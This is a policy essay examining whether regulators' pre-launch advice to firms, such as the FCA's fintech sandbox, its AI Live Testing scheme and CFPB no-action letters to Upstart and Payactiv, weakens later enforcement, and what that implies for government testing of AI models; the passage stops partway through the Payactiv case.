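# Does advice before launch weaken a regulator's later enforcement? Evidence from finance and health, and what it means for government testing of AI models

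## How advice before launch could weaken enforcement, and how one could tell

Pre-launch advice is guidance, feedback or testing that a public body gives one firm about a product before the firm sells or releases it. Medicines agencies advise drug companies on products they will later judge, and financial regulators help start-ups work out which rules apply to them. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, before developers release them. When one of these products goes wrong, a public authority has to decide whether to take enforcement action, which here means any act against the firm, such as fining it, suing it, withdrawing its permission or ordering a recall.

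Much of the modern debate developed around regulatory sandboxes, in which selected firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules eased. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one for financial technology in 2016. By 2023 there were about 100 sandbox initiatives worldwide, according to the law professor Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires member states to run or share sandboxes for AI.

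Critics suspect that a regulator that has helped a firm launch a product will be slow to punish that firm later. Defenders answer that the help leads firms to break fewer rules. Both could be true, which is partly why the dispute has lasted.

### What the regulator commits itself to

Advice ranges from informal comments to promises with legal weight. In *Regulatory Sandbox*, its guide for applicants, the FCA offers "informal steers" on early-stage products. A firm follows a steer at its own risk, because the FCA's senior managers may never have seen it and the FCA reserves the right to change its mind. Written individual guidance gives a firm more protection. Under *SUP 9.4 Reliance on individual guidance*, part of the FCA's rulebook, the regulator treats a firm that acts in line with current written guidance as having complied with the rule in question. The protection ends if circumstances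 change and the premises of the guidance no longer hold, and it may be weaker if the firm left something relevant out of its request. A waiver goes further by removing or changing the rule for the test, although the FCA cannot waive national or international law.

A no-action letter is a regulator's written statement that it does not intend to act against a firm for described conduct. The FCA's version lasts only as long as the sandbox test and covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action, so customers keep their claims. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has issued such letters for much longer. According to the SEC's *No Action Letters*, its staff tell the applicant that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts in the request. Staff may later change their position. The SEC (1980) told the public that it could rely on these letters as the views of the division that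 wrote them, but not as an official expression of the views of the Commission, whose members vote on whether to bring a case.

Sandbox trials combine several of these tools. The FCA gives each firm a case manager and, if the firm needs a licence, a restricted licence that covers only the agreed test. A product test may not commit the regulator to anything. In the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, firms try AI systems on real customers with the regulator's technical help. Two FCA managers, Towers and Mueller, write in *AI Live Testing* that the scheme does not approve or certify models and has no enforcement or supervisory function. But under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* (2026), staff may give participants individual guidance or waivers, and these can commit the regulator. Knowing only that a firm took part in a test therefore gives little indication of what the regulator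 promised.

A regulator also cannot promise that no one else will take action against a firm. FCA guidance does not bind the courts or remove a client's right to sue. In December 2018 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a sandbox that would protect firms from federal, state and private legal action. Twenty-two state attorneys general replied that it had no power to do this (Allen 2019, *Sandbox Boundaries*).

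A regulator that declines to punish a firm for following its written guidance is keeping its word. If the guidance was wrong, the public is still harmed, but the rules openly allow for that. Inaction is suspicious when the firm went beyond the guidance or had only an informal steer.

### Why an adviser might go easy

The oldest suspicion is capture, in which a regulator puts the interests or outlook of the firms it oversees ahead of the public's. This can happen without money or the promise of a job. Allen describes a "cognitive" kind, in which officials who get most of their information about an industry from the industry itself come to share its views. Complicated technology makes this worse, because officials have to trust claims they cannot check. Allen thinks a sandbox makes it worse still, turning the agency into a "cheerleader" for the firm because it picked the firm and is partly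 answerable for its success.

AI Live Testing shows how such conditions can arise without bad faith. Towers and Mueller call the scheme "a partnership". Under the FCA's terms, the regulator and the firm reach a shared understanding of the system's main risks and then evaluate the results together. If a customer is later harmed, the question may be whether the firm should have foreseen it, and the FCA will have helped to identify the risks the firm was expected to foresee. The FCA has hired an outside consultancy for technical expertise, which partly addresses Allen's worry about officials who cannot check what they are told, but the regulator and the firm still decide together what counts as a risk.

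Implied approval arises outside the regulator, when people believe, or a firm claims, that contact with the regulator means the product has passed. Knight and Mitchell's *The Sandbox Paradox* points out that investors may take admission to a sandbox as a sign that officials have examined the firm and think well of it. Many sandboxes require participants to state that taking part is no endorsement, but customers may not read the disclaimer. The belief can weaken enforcement in two ways. More people buy the product, so withdrawing it hurts more of them. The firm can also argue that the regulator led it to think nothing was wrong, though the strength of that argument in court depends on legal doctrines of reliance.

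Firms want this reassurance. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, most of them from organisations the FCA does not regulate. Respondents said that "regulatory comfort" could take much of the risk out of new uses of AI, and they asked the FCA to keep the testing separate from its supervision of firms.

Reluctance to sanction means that a regulator does not act on a breach it would have acted on had it not advised the firm. A public case against an advised firm may reveal that the regulator's staff saw the product before launch and missed the fault. To avoid that embarrassment, even an official who thinks the firm behaved disgracefully may prefer a private settlement to a hearing at which the agency's own emails come out. This is a plausible guess about incentives, but it is very hard to document because few officials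 would write the reason down.

### What the adviser gains

The opposing argument is that advice before launch can prevent breaches. A firm that learns in March that its product would break a rule can fix it before selling it in June, so no customer is harmed. The FCA says its sandbox offers help with building in consumer safeguards.

Advice also informs the regulator. The FCA calls what firms tell it during AI Live Testing "material intelligence", including intelligence on key risks. Even Allen, a critic of sandboxes, wrote in 2019 that educating regulators was the best justification for having them. By 2025 Allen was more doubtful, because firms volunteer for sandboxes, so regulators learn nothing there about firms whose products already comply or firms that claim the law does not apply to them. Regulators may also learn as much from informal conversations with start-ups. This objection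 matters most when regulators write rules. A regulator deciding whether to sue a particular firm does not need a representative sample. It needs to know about that firm, which it already does from advising it.

Finally, advice takes away the excuse of ignorance. The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* lists what the regulator weighs before it fines or censures anyone, including whether the breach was deliberate or reckless, whether the FCA had earlier asked the firm to put something right and how far the firm did so, and whether it had ever sent the firm a private warning. The FCA also promises there not to act against behaviour it considers in line with its guidance at the time. On paper, then, officials can hold ignored advice against a firm as well as protect firms that followed it, but it is unclear whether they are as ready to penalise as to protect.

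### An illustrative decision rule

A toy model helps to keep these arguments apart. It is an illustration, and no agency decides this way with a calculator. Suppose that a regulator acts against a firm if

p × B > C + E

where p is the chance that the case succeeds, B is the benefit to the public if it does, C is the cost of bringing it, and E is the embarrassment to the regulator.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.6, B is 100 and C is 40. If the regulator has never met the firm, E is zero, so the left side is 60, the right side is 40, and the regulator acts. If the regulator advised the firm and missed the fault, E might be 25. The right side then rises to 65 and the regulator holds back, though the breach is just as bad. But an adviser also has test records and understands the product. If that raises p to 0.8 and lowers C to 30, the left side is 80, the right side is 55, and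 the regulator acts. If the firm can also make a believable claim that the regulator approved the product, and p falls to 0.5 as a result, the left side drops to 50 and the regulator holds back again.

So advice raises p by providing better evidence and a record of warnings, but also lowers it by implying approval. It lowers C when the regulator has prepared in advance, and raises C when many customers have come to depend on the product. Capture mainly lowers the regulator's estimate of B, since an official who has absorbed the firm's outlook will underestimate the harm. The true B may be larger than for an unadvised firm if implied approval drew in trusting customers.

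The embarrassment term, E, can change sign. It is negative if the adviser warned against the very feature that failed, because a prosecution then makes the adviser look prescient. It also turns negative when newspapers are already full of stories about victims, because doing nothing is then more embarrassing than acting. The model therefore predicts that an adviser that missed a fault will be slow to enforce while few people know about the fault and quick once it is widely known. If a different authority enforces, E largely disappears from its calculation because the embarrassment is the adviser's alone, although the adviser may still hold evidence that would raise p.

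### What the existing studies measure

None of this shows how large the terms are, and research on sandboxes has mostly measured how participating firms fare. Allen reviewed ten years of that research. The FCA assessed its own work favourably in 2017, and independent studies, chiefly of the British scheme, then examined whether participants raised more money, survived longer or obtained more patents. Allen concludes that sandboxes benefit participating firms, but that the evidence does not show anything about their effect on regulation as a whole. The closest the review comes to evidence on later enforcement is a qualitative study of Canadian crypto trading platforms.

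Allen is a committed critic who argues from incentives more than from data when discussing capture. But defenders who say that advice makes enforcement sharper have no measurements to support that claim either.

Two other points in the review suggest that enforcement can suffer even when the regulator is impartial. First, staff who spend time on guidance have less time for investigations. In a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, which Allen cites, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. Second, a firm becomes harder to restrain once it has employees and customers, so regulators find themselves "boxed-in". Allen presents this as a danger of sandboxes, and it is one if the firm entered the market through a sandbox. But a regulator would face much the same problem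 with a firm that grew large without any advice.

Knight and Mitchell also worry that sandboxes could disadvantage competitors. A firm inside a sandbox may enter the market sooner and more cheaply, and it gets answers directly from the regulator, while its rivals must pay a law firm for advice that gives them less certainty. The enforcement team could also favor sandbox firms if it comes to see them as "good" and other firms as "bad", and so treats the same conduct differently. Knight and Mitchell present this as a risk to watch for, because they had little data to test it.

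They propose that agencies tell their enforcement staff that staying out of a sandbox is no sign of bad faith, and that agencies treat outsiders who acted in good faith, and who will compensate their customers, as gently as insiders. Someone worried about capture would instead treat insiders as severely as outsiders. Advised firms would be treated more leniently than others whether the regulator was too hard on outsiders or too soft on insiders, so the gap alone cannot show which problem it has.

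### Why counting sanctions misleads

If advised firms receive fewer sanctions, that does not show that the regulator is more lenient with them, because they may break the rules less often. Suppose that a regulator has advised 100 firms and has had no such contact with another 100. Ten of the advised firms and twenty of the others break the rules, and the regulator punishes half of the violators in each group. Five advised firms and ten others are punished, so the advised firms are half as likely to be punished even though the regulator is equally firm with both groups.

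The count would also be five sanctions against ten if 20 of the advised firms broke the rules and the regulator punished only a quarter of them. In this case, the regulator really would have become more lenient. The two cases differ in the number of violators, which nobody knows.

Even if data showed that advised firms broke the rules half as often as other firms, the cause could equally be the advice or a selection effect, meaning a difference between the groups that existed before the advice. Under the FCA's entry conditions for AI Live Testing, for example, an applicant should already have identified its system's risks, tested the system to some extent and shaped it around principles of good governance, and should be willing to work openly with the regulator. Such firms would probably have broken fewer rules even without advice. Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction.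 A firm whose product fits the existing rules has little reason to apply to a sandbox that eases them, so the firms that do apply may be more likely to break the rules.

A lottery among eligible applicants would solve the selection problem. The FCA could hold one, since it may have more qualified applicants than places, but a panel chooses the firms instead, partly on how innovative their proposals are. Even with a lottery, the sample would be too small for a useful statistical analysis. The scheme planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms, and 20 firms with the breach rate from the example would produce two violators and one sanction. The FCA has promised an evaluation, but its purpose is to judge whether the scheme met its stated objectives.

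Differences in detection can also make enforcement look weaker for advised firms. A regulator that watches a firm closely will see small breaches it would have missed elsewhere, and will sensibly deal with many of them by telephone. Its rate of punishment per known breach is then lower for advised firms, even if it treats every serious breach alike. Outsiders also often cannot tell which firms had advice. The FCA, for example, gives individual guidance orally as well as in writing, and publishes it only if it chooses to turn it into general guidance.

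### What to ask of each case

That leaves individual cases, where one can at least look at the sequence of events. The same questions apply to all of them.

To tell whether advice weakened enforcement in a particular case, one can first check what the public body advised and in what form, because informal guidance, a waiver and a test result leave it more or less free to act later. The second thing to check is what the firm told customers, investors or a court about the contact. If the firm implied that it had approval, its advertisements and pleadings should show this, and a regulator that objected to such claims early on has shown some independence. The third is what went wrong, and whether it was part of what the adviser had looked at. If the failure lay in something the firm concealed or added afterwards, the adviser has little reason to be embarrassed.

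Who acted, and when, can help show whether advice weakened enforcement. If the regulator that gave the advice acted before any scandal, that is strong evidence against the idea that advisers cannot punish. If a different authority acted and the adviser did not, the adviser may have been reluctant, but there are other possible explanations. The FCA, for example, considers whether another authority's action would be adequate before taking its own, so its inaction might reflect an ordinary division of labour.

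The last question, usually the hardest, is whether something other than the advice explains the outcome. New political leadership can end an enforcement programme for advised and unadvised firms alike. The law may be weak, funding may have run out, or the product may by then have too many users to withdraw. The best comparison would be with a similar firm that committed a similar breach under the same regulator in the same years but received no advice, though few cases have such a firm.

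## Britain's financial sandbox

Britain's sandbox is a promising place to look for such pairs of firms. The FCA names the firms it accepts, and economists have compared them with similar firms outside on how much money they raised and how many survived. But nobody seems to have checked systematically how many the FCA later punished.

### Getting in and running a test

To enter the sandbox, a firm must do financial business in Britain or support another firm that does, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Its idea must be genuinely new and bring consumers an identifiable benefit, and the firm must need the sandbox and be ready to test. Applications opened in June 2016. The journalist Ellis reported in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox* that 69 firms applied for the first cohort and the FCA accepted 24. The FCA named 18 that were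 about to start, including HSBC, Lloyds and the charity Citizens Advice, and moved the other six to the second cohort. Across the two cohorts, the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of them had tested or were testing by October 2017. Some of the other nine never secured the business partners they needed.

Most participants were unlicensed start-ups, so the FCA used the restricted licence more than any other tool. Most firms that received one went on to get a full licence. The FCA offers a no-action letter only where it cannot give individual guidance or a waiver and thinks the circumstances of the test justify the letter.

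The FCA comes closest to sharing responsibility for a product when it helps to design the safeguards. One start-up promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the owner 95% of its value without interest. The FCA made the start-up hold extra capital in case many homes failed to sell. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to promise full refunds if the money went missing. In most tests of automated financial advice, a qualified human adviser checked the algorithm's advice. One firm sent customers their automated report at once but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed the advice was suitable.

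Every firm also needed a plan for closing its test early without hurting customers, and one used its plan when too few customers signed up. The FCA reported that all the tests kept to its standard safeguards. However, it was judging tests it had helped to design, and its finding covers a few months of business with a limited number of customers. The breaches relevant to this report would mostly come later, once a firm had launched in the open market and its case officer had moved on to another firm.

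### The case officer as advocate

The fullest account of how officials and firms treated each other is Fahy's doctoral thesis, *Regulator reputation and the successful governance of innovation* (2022). Fahy interviewed 15 firms that had been in the sandbox and six that had not, and also ran a small survey. Most participants liked their case officers and described them with words such as "shepherd" and "translator". Three said they would have dropped out if their officer had been stricter, rather than giving them extra time or reading the rules in a way that let the test go ahead.

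Officers also spoke to banks and insurers on firms' behalf. A start-up often could not get a licence without a bank or an insurer as a partner, but banks and insurers did not want to work with an unlicensed start-up. Several participants said their case officer broke the deadlock by telling the prospective partner that the FCA found the test acceptable. One took its insurer to see the FCA and got the insurer's agreement. Another recalled FCA staff suggesting to banks that they talk to the company.

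So some of the implied approval came from the regulator. In these accounts, well-meaning officials gave the reassurance themselves, whereas critics tend to picture a firm exaggerating its contact with officials. Fahy discusses "riskwashing", in which a superficial assessment makes a product look safe. She found no sign that the FCA's assessments were more superficial than its ordinary licensing, and most firms found them demanding. But some partners were satisfied as soon as a firm was admitted to the sandbox, before it had tested anything.

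Participants did not think they could change the rules. One said that a firm's arguments "don't matter", and others learned that the FCA would not compromise on the substance. They had much more influence over how they would comply. The FCA often sets broad principles and lets firms propose how to meet them, and a new product may have no earlier example to copy. Officials rarely gave a definite answer, and several firms came to believe that the FCA spoke in "code", giving advice through carefully chosen questions about their procedures.

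This could complicate enforcement years later. Suppose a firm's method turns out to harm customers, and the firm says it explained the method to its case officer, who asked questions and raised no objection. The FCA could still act because the officer never approved the method in writing, but it would have to explain publicly what the officer had meant by those questions. A written refusal or approval would be much easier to deal with. Fahy's interviews do not include such a dispute, but they show that firms were treating informal signals as guidance, even though most understood that the FCA did not formally endorse what they did.

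Other parts of the thesis give reason to doubt that advice makes the whole agency lenient. Participants distinguished sharply between the innovation team and the rest of the FCA. One described the enforcement side as "cops" who assume that financial firms cannot be trusted, and some former participants were nervous about returning to the agency with a new product. If they were right, the officials embarrassed by a failed product would not be the ones who bring the case. But the firms seldom met enforcement staff and may have misjudged them.

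Fahy also asked whether the experience changed how firms intended to behave. Nearly all those that had worked closely with their case officer were more willing to cooperate with the FCA afterwards. Some said they would now tell the FCA about possible breaches of their own, and one said it would approach the regulator before a problem grew. Their willingness to obey the rules had not changed, mainly because, they said, it had always been high. Fahy considered whether this reflected a cosy relationship that did nothing for compliance, and found no evidence of harmful capture. However, firms that volunteer for an interview about regulation are unlikely to admit that they care little about it.

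Besides improving attitudes, advice can prevent breaches by leading firms to change their products. Several firms redesigned theirs after learning what the rules would require. Some did so to stay outside a rule, and one spoke of tweaking its business model to avoid a capital requirement. A firm cannot break a rule that does not apply to it, so such changes would reduce later sanctions even if customers were no safer. The interviews rarely touched on inspections or enforcement, which Fahy names as a limit of the study.

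### What the funding studies found

Investors seem to have responded to the sandbox much as the business partners did. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) covers the five cohorts that entered between November 2016 and April 2019. The FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants, and 56 of the accepted firms had good enough data for the main analysis. Because firms entered at different times, the economists could compare those already inside with those that would enter later. This removes some of the selection effect, since the FCA eventually accepted both groups.

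After a firm entered the sandbox, its chance of raising capital in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about 50% on the average of 6.1%. The amount raised went up by about 15%, or $700,000 on an average deal. A second comparison, of 54 sandbox firms with 158 outside firms similar in age, location, industry and other characteristics, gave almost the same results.

The 50% figure is the more reliable of the two. For the other, firms raised nothing in most quarters, so Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the resulting percentage depends partly on whether amounts are in dollars or thousands of dollars. They also tried statistical models built for data with many zeros, and the effect remained positive and significant.

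The economists favour the explanation that investors paid more attention to firms in the sandbox because supervision gave them better information. The increase was larger for young and small firms, about which little is known, and among foreign investors and investors who had not backed the firm before. Firms also seem to have saved on legal costs, since the increase was about half as large where the chief executive had a background in law or finance.

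They acknowledge that entry could also have served as a "stamp of approval", and their evidence does not separate the two explanations very well. A foreign investor who knows nothing about a start-up has the most to gain from real information, but is also the most likely to rely on a stamp. The timing fits the stamp explanation fairly well. Funding was already higher in the first quarter after entry, when a six-month test would still have been running and had no final results. It peaked in the third quarter, and the effect faded after about two years. Still, investors may have learned something true from the stamp, because the FCA had picked the firm from among other applicants and was watching it.

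The difference between the two explanations matters for enforcement. If investors relied on the FCA's choice of a firm rather than studying its test results, a later case against the firm would also call that choice into question. The FCA counted the reassurance as a success, noting in its 2017 report that at least 40% of the firms that finished testing in the first cohort received investment during or after their tests.

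Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found less evidence that participants benefited. They matched each sandbox start-up with another from the same industry and founding year, giving 38 pairs with funding data and 46 with company accounts. Sandbox firms had about twice as many employees as their matches and were more likely to raise money, but they were already ahead before they entered, and their results did not improve significantly afterwards. Their lead seemed to come more from the sandbox selecting stronger firms than from any benefit of taking part.

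The two studies contradict each other less than it seems. Hellmann and colleagues estimated that the chance of raising money in a quarter fell by 1.4 percentage points after firms entered the sandbox, but their published test statistic implies a margin of error of about seven points either way. The 3.1-point rise that Cornelli's team found is within that range. Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how each team adjusted for characteristics such as a firm's age. The samples are too small to safely conclude either that the sandbox does nothing for participants or that it raises their funding by exactly 15%.

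Hellmann and colleagues' stronger finding concerns firms that never took part. When a company entered the sandbox, more fast-growing start-ups appeared in the same industry two or three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. One possible reason is imitation. They give the example of an early crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone who started a similar platform afterwards knew the regulator would probably accept the same method.

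This complicates any comparison between advised and unadvised firms. If firms outside the sandbox copy a method the FCA accepted inside it, they have indirectly received some of the advice. The FCA might then find it awkward to punish either group for using that method. It would treat both groups the same, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that advice had no effect on enforcement.

Neither funding study tests enforcement. Cornelli and colleagues come closest when they look at survival. By early 2022, the official company register listed about 25% of the sandbox firms as dissolved, dormant or in liquidation, against about 40% of the matched firms. This measure of failure includes start-ups that broke no rule but ran out of customers, and leaves out firms that paid a heavy fine and kept trading.

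### Has the FCA punished firms from its sandbox?

Whether the FCA has ever fined a start-up over the product it tested in the sandbox is an open question. In principle, anyone could check by comparing the names of accepted firms with the formal notices against sanctioned firms, both of which the FCA publishes. Neither funding study made this comparison, nor did Fahy, and Allen's review of a decade of research doesn't report one.

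Searching the FCA's sandbox list for familiar names would be misleading, because its nearly 200 entries include several large banks that regulators have penalised for many different things. NatWest is listed for a project that used blockchain technology to help organisations run shared software. The FCA also prosecuted NatWest, and in December 2021 a court fined it £264.8 million for breaching money-laundering rules. The case concerned cash deposits by a gold dealer, and the breaches had ended by the middle of 2016, about when the sandbox opened. This shows that the FCA will take a sandbox participant to court, but not that it will do so over something it advised on.

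Other entries cause the opposite problem, because some are technology suppliers that may not carry on regulated business, which gives the FCA much less power to punish them. For the first seven cohorts, the list no longer shows when each firm joined, and it often gives a brand name instead of the legal name that a formal notice would use. A careful study would have to trace each company, check whether it still held a licence, and separate licences that the FCA cancelled as a punishment from those that firms gave up when they closed. It would also need to read each notice to see whether the breach was related to the tested product.

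Even then, there might be too few fines to draw a firm conclusion. If the FCA fined one small firm in a thousand each year and treated sandbox firms the same, a hundred sandbox start-ups would produce about one fine in ten years. The chance of seeing none would be more than one in three, so an absence of fines would not show that the FCA had been lenient.

### Monzo and Starling

Monzo and Starling, two well-known banks that customers use mainly through an app, offer a rougher test. They are not on the sandbox list, but they had a different kind of help. In January 2016 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, opened a New Bank Start-up Unit to guide would-be banks through licensing and their first years. Monzo and Starling both received licences that summer. Starling dates from 2014 and Monzo from 2015, so both had begun preparing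 before the unit opened, and it is unclear how much its advice shaped them.

The FCA later fined Starling about £29 million in 2024 and Monzo about £21 million in 2025 because their checks against financial crime had not kept up with their growth. Both banks had also agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while they repaired their controls, but each then took on tens of thousands of such customers.

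Early help with a licence therefore does not protect a bank permanently. This refutes the simplest version of the critics' argument but does little to weaken a more careful one. The fines came eight and nine years after the licences, for failures that developed as the banks grew, so the officials who had guided the applications had no particular reason to feel embarrassed. The FCA also had an unusually easy case, because each bank had broken an agreement by continuing to do what the FCA had told it to stop. This fits the idea that a record of earlier contact can help an enforcer, but the contact that helped was supervision long after launch.

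Metro Bank is a possible comparison because it opened in 2010, before the start-up unit existed. In 2024 the FCA fined it about £16.7 million for failing to monitor transactions properly for signs of money laundering. Nothing in the three fines suggests that the FCA was more lenient with the two younger banks. But the breaches differed in kind and scale, Metro Bank must also have talked to regulators before it opened, and three cases are too few to reveal a modest difference in treatment. They also don't show how many other breaches the FCA chose to settle privately.

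### The new AI schemes

The FCA continued to work with Monzo after fining it in July 2025. The regulator opened applications for AI Live Testing on 9 July that year and began work with the first firms in October, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Feedback Statement 25/5* (2025). The FCA named Monzo in the first group, along with NatWest, Santander, the pensions company Scottish Widows and three smaller firms. Applications for a second group closed in March 2026, and an evaluation is due in early 2027, according to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025).

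The scheme does not approve AI systems, but in its April 2025 proposal the FCA offered participants "regulatory support and regulatory comfort", and firms repeated the second phrase in their feedback. A bank's lawyers would probably take "comfort" to include some expectation of milder treatment, though it might simply mean knowing how the FCA interprets its own rules.

The Supercharged Sandbox, which the FCA also launched in 2025, gives firms at an earlier stage computing power and data for experiments with AI. According to Charltons Quantum, a law firm's site, the scheme changes no rules and waives no requirements, and the FCA warns that taking part "does not indicate FCA approval, endorsement, or authorisation". The regulator therefore commits itself to much less than it does with a waiver or written guidance in the original sandbox.

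Firms still advertise their association with the FCA. FinregE, which sells software for following financial regulation, announced that it was one of 50 firms chosen for the first group, that entry had been highly competitive and that it would work directly with the "renowned regulator". The announcement didn't claim the FCA's approval, but a bank shopping for compliance software might take it as a good sign that the FCA had chosen FinregE. Many participants may have the same incentive to advertise, since sellers of such software made up 38% of applicants, according to the FCA's *Innovation insights*.

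For the second group, the FCA accepted 21 of 199 applicants. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, is giving them access to Claude and its coding tools, while the chip company NVIDIA continues to provide computing power. The FCA describes Anthropic's role as supporting the participants' development work. The FCA is not testing Claude, and it gives firms that build products on the model no assurance that it is suitable. But if such a product later harmed customers, the FCA would be investigating a product built in its own sandbox, with tools from a company it had brought in.

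Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a banking conference in December 2025 that the regulator would not "come after you every time something goes wrong" with AI, according to *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025) from Starling Insights, which is unrelated to Starling Bank. He also ruled out new rules specific to AI because the technology changes every three to six months. In a 2026 speech, published as the FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi described a growing role for "stewardship, as well as supervision", including helping firms through technological change. He also insisted in that speech that responsibility for regulated activities must stay clear, according to Corporate Adviser's *Nikhil Rathi*.

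Taken literally, the FCA's promise not to pursue every mistake commits it to very little, since no regulator pursues every mistake. But the tone is more permissive than firms are used to, partly for political reasons. The government has asked financial regulators to take more risks to support growth, and Rathi told the news service MLex that people must be ready for "a few more things to go wrong".

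Rathi was speaking about firms in general and did not promise gentler treatment to those that test with the FCA. This makes the new schemes' effect on enforcement harder to detect. If the FCA brings few cases over AI in the next few years, the cause could be a policy of tolerance towards all firms, in which case those in AI Live Testing would have escaped punishment anyway. Reluctance to punish advised firms would show only if the FCA acted against an outsider for a mistake that it had left unpunished in a participant. Even that would be hard to judge without AI-specific rules, because each case would depend on what was reasonable for a particular firm at the time.

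## The US consumer finance bureau, Upstart and Payactiv

It is unclear whether the FCA has ever had to decide whether to punish a firm over the product it tested in the sandbox. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders and other financial firms on behalf of consumers, had problems with two products it had advised on. Upstart uses AI to assess loan applicants, and Payactiv lets workers draw their wages before payday. The bureau gave both firms special legal protection, which ended for both in June 2022.

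### What the bureau promised Upstart

Upstart supplies banks with a model that sets each applicant's interest rate and the most they can borrow. The model uses education and employment history as well as ordinary credit records. Education and employment history can help predict who will repay, but using them can also lead a lender to unintentionally treat racial groups differently. For example, if graduates of some universities get cheaper loans, racial groups that are underrepresented at those universities may pay more on average. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, but it was unclear how it applied to a model like Upstart's.

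In September 2017 the bureau issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart, and announced that its staff had "no present intent" to recommend action against the company under the Act. The CFPB (2020) made a stronger promise in a second letter in November 2020. For three years the bureau itself would not bring a case against Upstart over alleged discrimination by the model described in its application, and Upstart could "reasonably rely" on that.

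In return, Upstart had to notify the bureau before making significant changes to the model. It also had to test the model regularly for unequal effects on different groups, send the bureau the results, and look for less discriminatory alternatives that would still meet its business needs. The bureau wrote in the letter that it was not endorsing the product or interpreting the law. The promise covered only Upstart, not the banks that lent through it.

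The bureau could end the letter early, for instance if the model did not perform as Upstart had described. Even then, it could not punish Upstart for what it had done under the letter unless Upstart had failed to follow the terms in good faith and had caused substantial injury. Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021. The letter covered unsecured loans, which probably made up most of that total, so the bureau had largely given up the power to sue Upstart for discrimination in that year's lending. Advising before problems appeared did limit later enforcement here, though because of an open promise and not reluctance to sanction.

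### Upstart's figures and the bureau's name

The bureau had also helped to advertise the model. In August 2019 it published *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, which gave results from tests Upstart had run on its own model. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical model that used only traditional credit data, and the average annual interest rate on its approved loans was 16% lower. The bureau noted that it had not replicated the analysis and was not endorsing the company.

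Those caveats disappeared almost at once. On the same day, Upstart told its readers that "according to the CFPB" its model approved 27% more borrowers. The next day NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, described the figures as "the bureau's testing results" in *CFPB publishes update on credit access*. In *CFPB Releases Outcomes from Use of Alternative Data in Credit Underwriting*, AFSA, another trade association, called them some of the bureau's findings from its "close observations" of the models. Neither association had an obvious reason to exaggerate on Upstart's behalf. They seem to have assumed that the bureau had produced the figures because they were on its website.

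The post also reported that Upstart's tests showed no disparities by race, sex or age that called for further analysis under the company's compliance plan. Around the time Upstart went public in December 2020, several non-profit groups objected to its use of educational data, and the company agreed to let an independent monitor examine the model. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) reports that the monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants, and that the firm ended the arrangement after it and Upstart could not agree on how to assess compliance with the Act.

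The two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. Upstart tested whether its model produced larger disparities than a traditional one, and a traditional model can have large disparities too. The monitor also examined the model in later years. A disparity does not prove that a lender broke the law, since the lender may be able to show that the model serves a legitimate business need and that no fairer model would meet that need. But the 2019 post gave readers little reason to expect that an outside examiner might find a problem.

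### How Upstart's letter ended

The bureau says Upstart told it on 13 April 2022 that the company intended to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The bureau asked for time to study them. According to Banking Dive, the bureau replaced its innovation office in late May and played down no-action letters, and three days later, on Friday 27 May, Upstart asked to shorten the term of its own letter so that it would expire on the Monday. The bureau treated this as a request to end the letter, and ended it on 8 June.

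Upstart wanted to change the model quickly because credit markets were volatile, as RegReport's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022) recounts. This concern was reasonable, because a lender whose model is slow to adjust to a worsening economy may make loans that people cannot repay, which hurts them as well as the lender.

In its termination order, quoted by the lawyers' blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the bureau wrote that it had not endorsed the model and had not done the analysis needed to decide whether the model violated the Act. By then, its agreement not to sue Upstart over that question had been in place for nearly five years. The bureau can issue a no-action letter without such an analysis, but it admitted in the order that the public could easily mistake a letter for a finding that the firm complies.

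The bureau then said that, because people might mistake the letter for an endorsement, it could only sustain the letter responsibly by monitoring the model and its changes more rigorously, "which would take more time and resources". Implied approval therefore meant the bureau had to do some of the work that outsiders assumed it had already done, and Upstart did not want to wait.

After Upstart left the letter, it no longer had special duties to report changes and send test results. The company said it would keep testing every update before using it. The bureau could still demand information from Upstart, as from any similar lender, and could again sue over its future lending. But it no longer received the regular reports that would have helped it decide whether to sue.

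### Payactiv's safe harbour

Payactiv works with employers. When an employee asks for wages they have already earned, Payactiv arranges the payment and recovers the money from the next paycheck. Consumer groups call this a loan, while providers say that people are only receiving their own money. The distinction matters because the Truth in Lending Act requires lenders to disclose what their credit costs.

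In November 2020 the bureau issued a general opinion that certain free services of this kind were not credit, and it invited firms that charged small fees to apply for individual approval. Payactiv applied, and in December it received a safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. The approval covered specified products, for which Payactiv charged up to $5 per two-week pay period, plus $1.99 for each instant transfer. No other firm in the business received such an approval.

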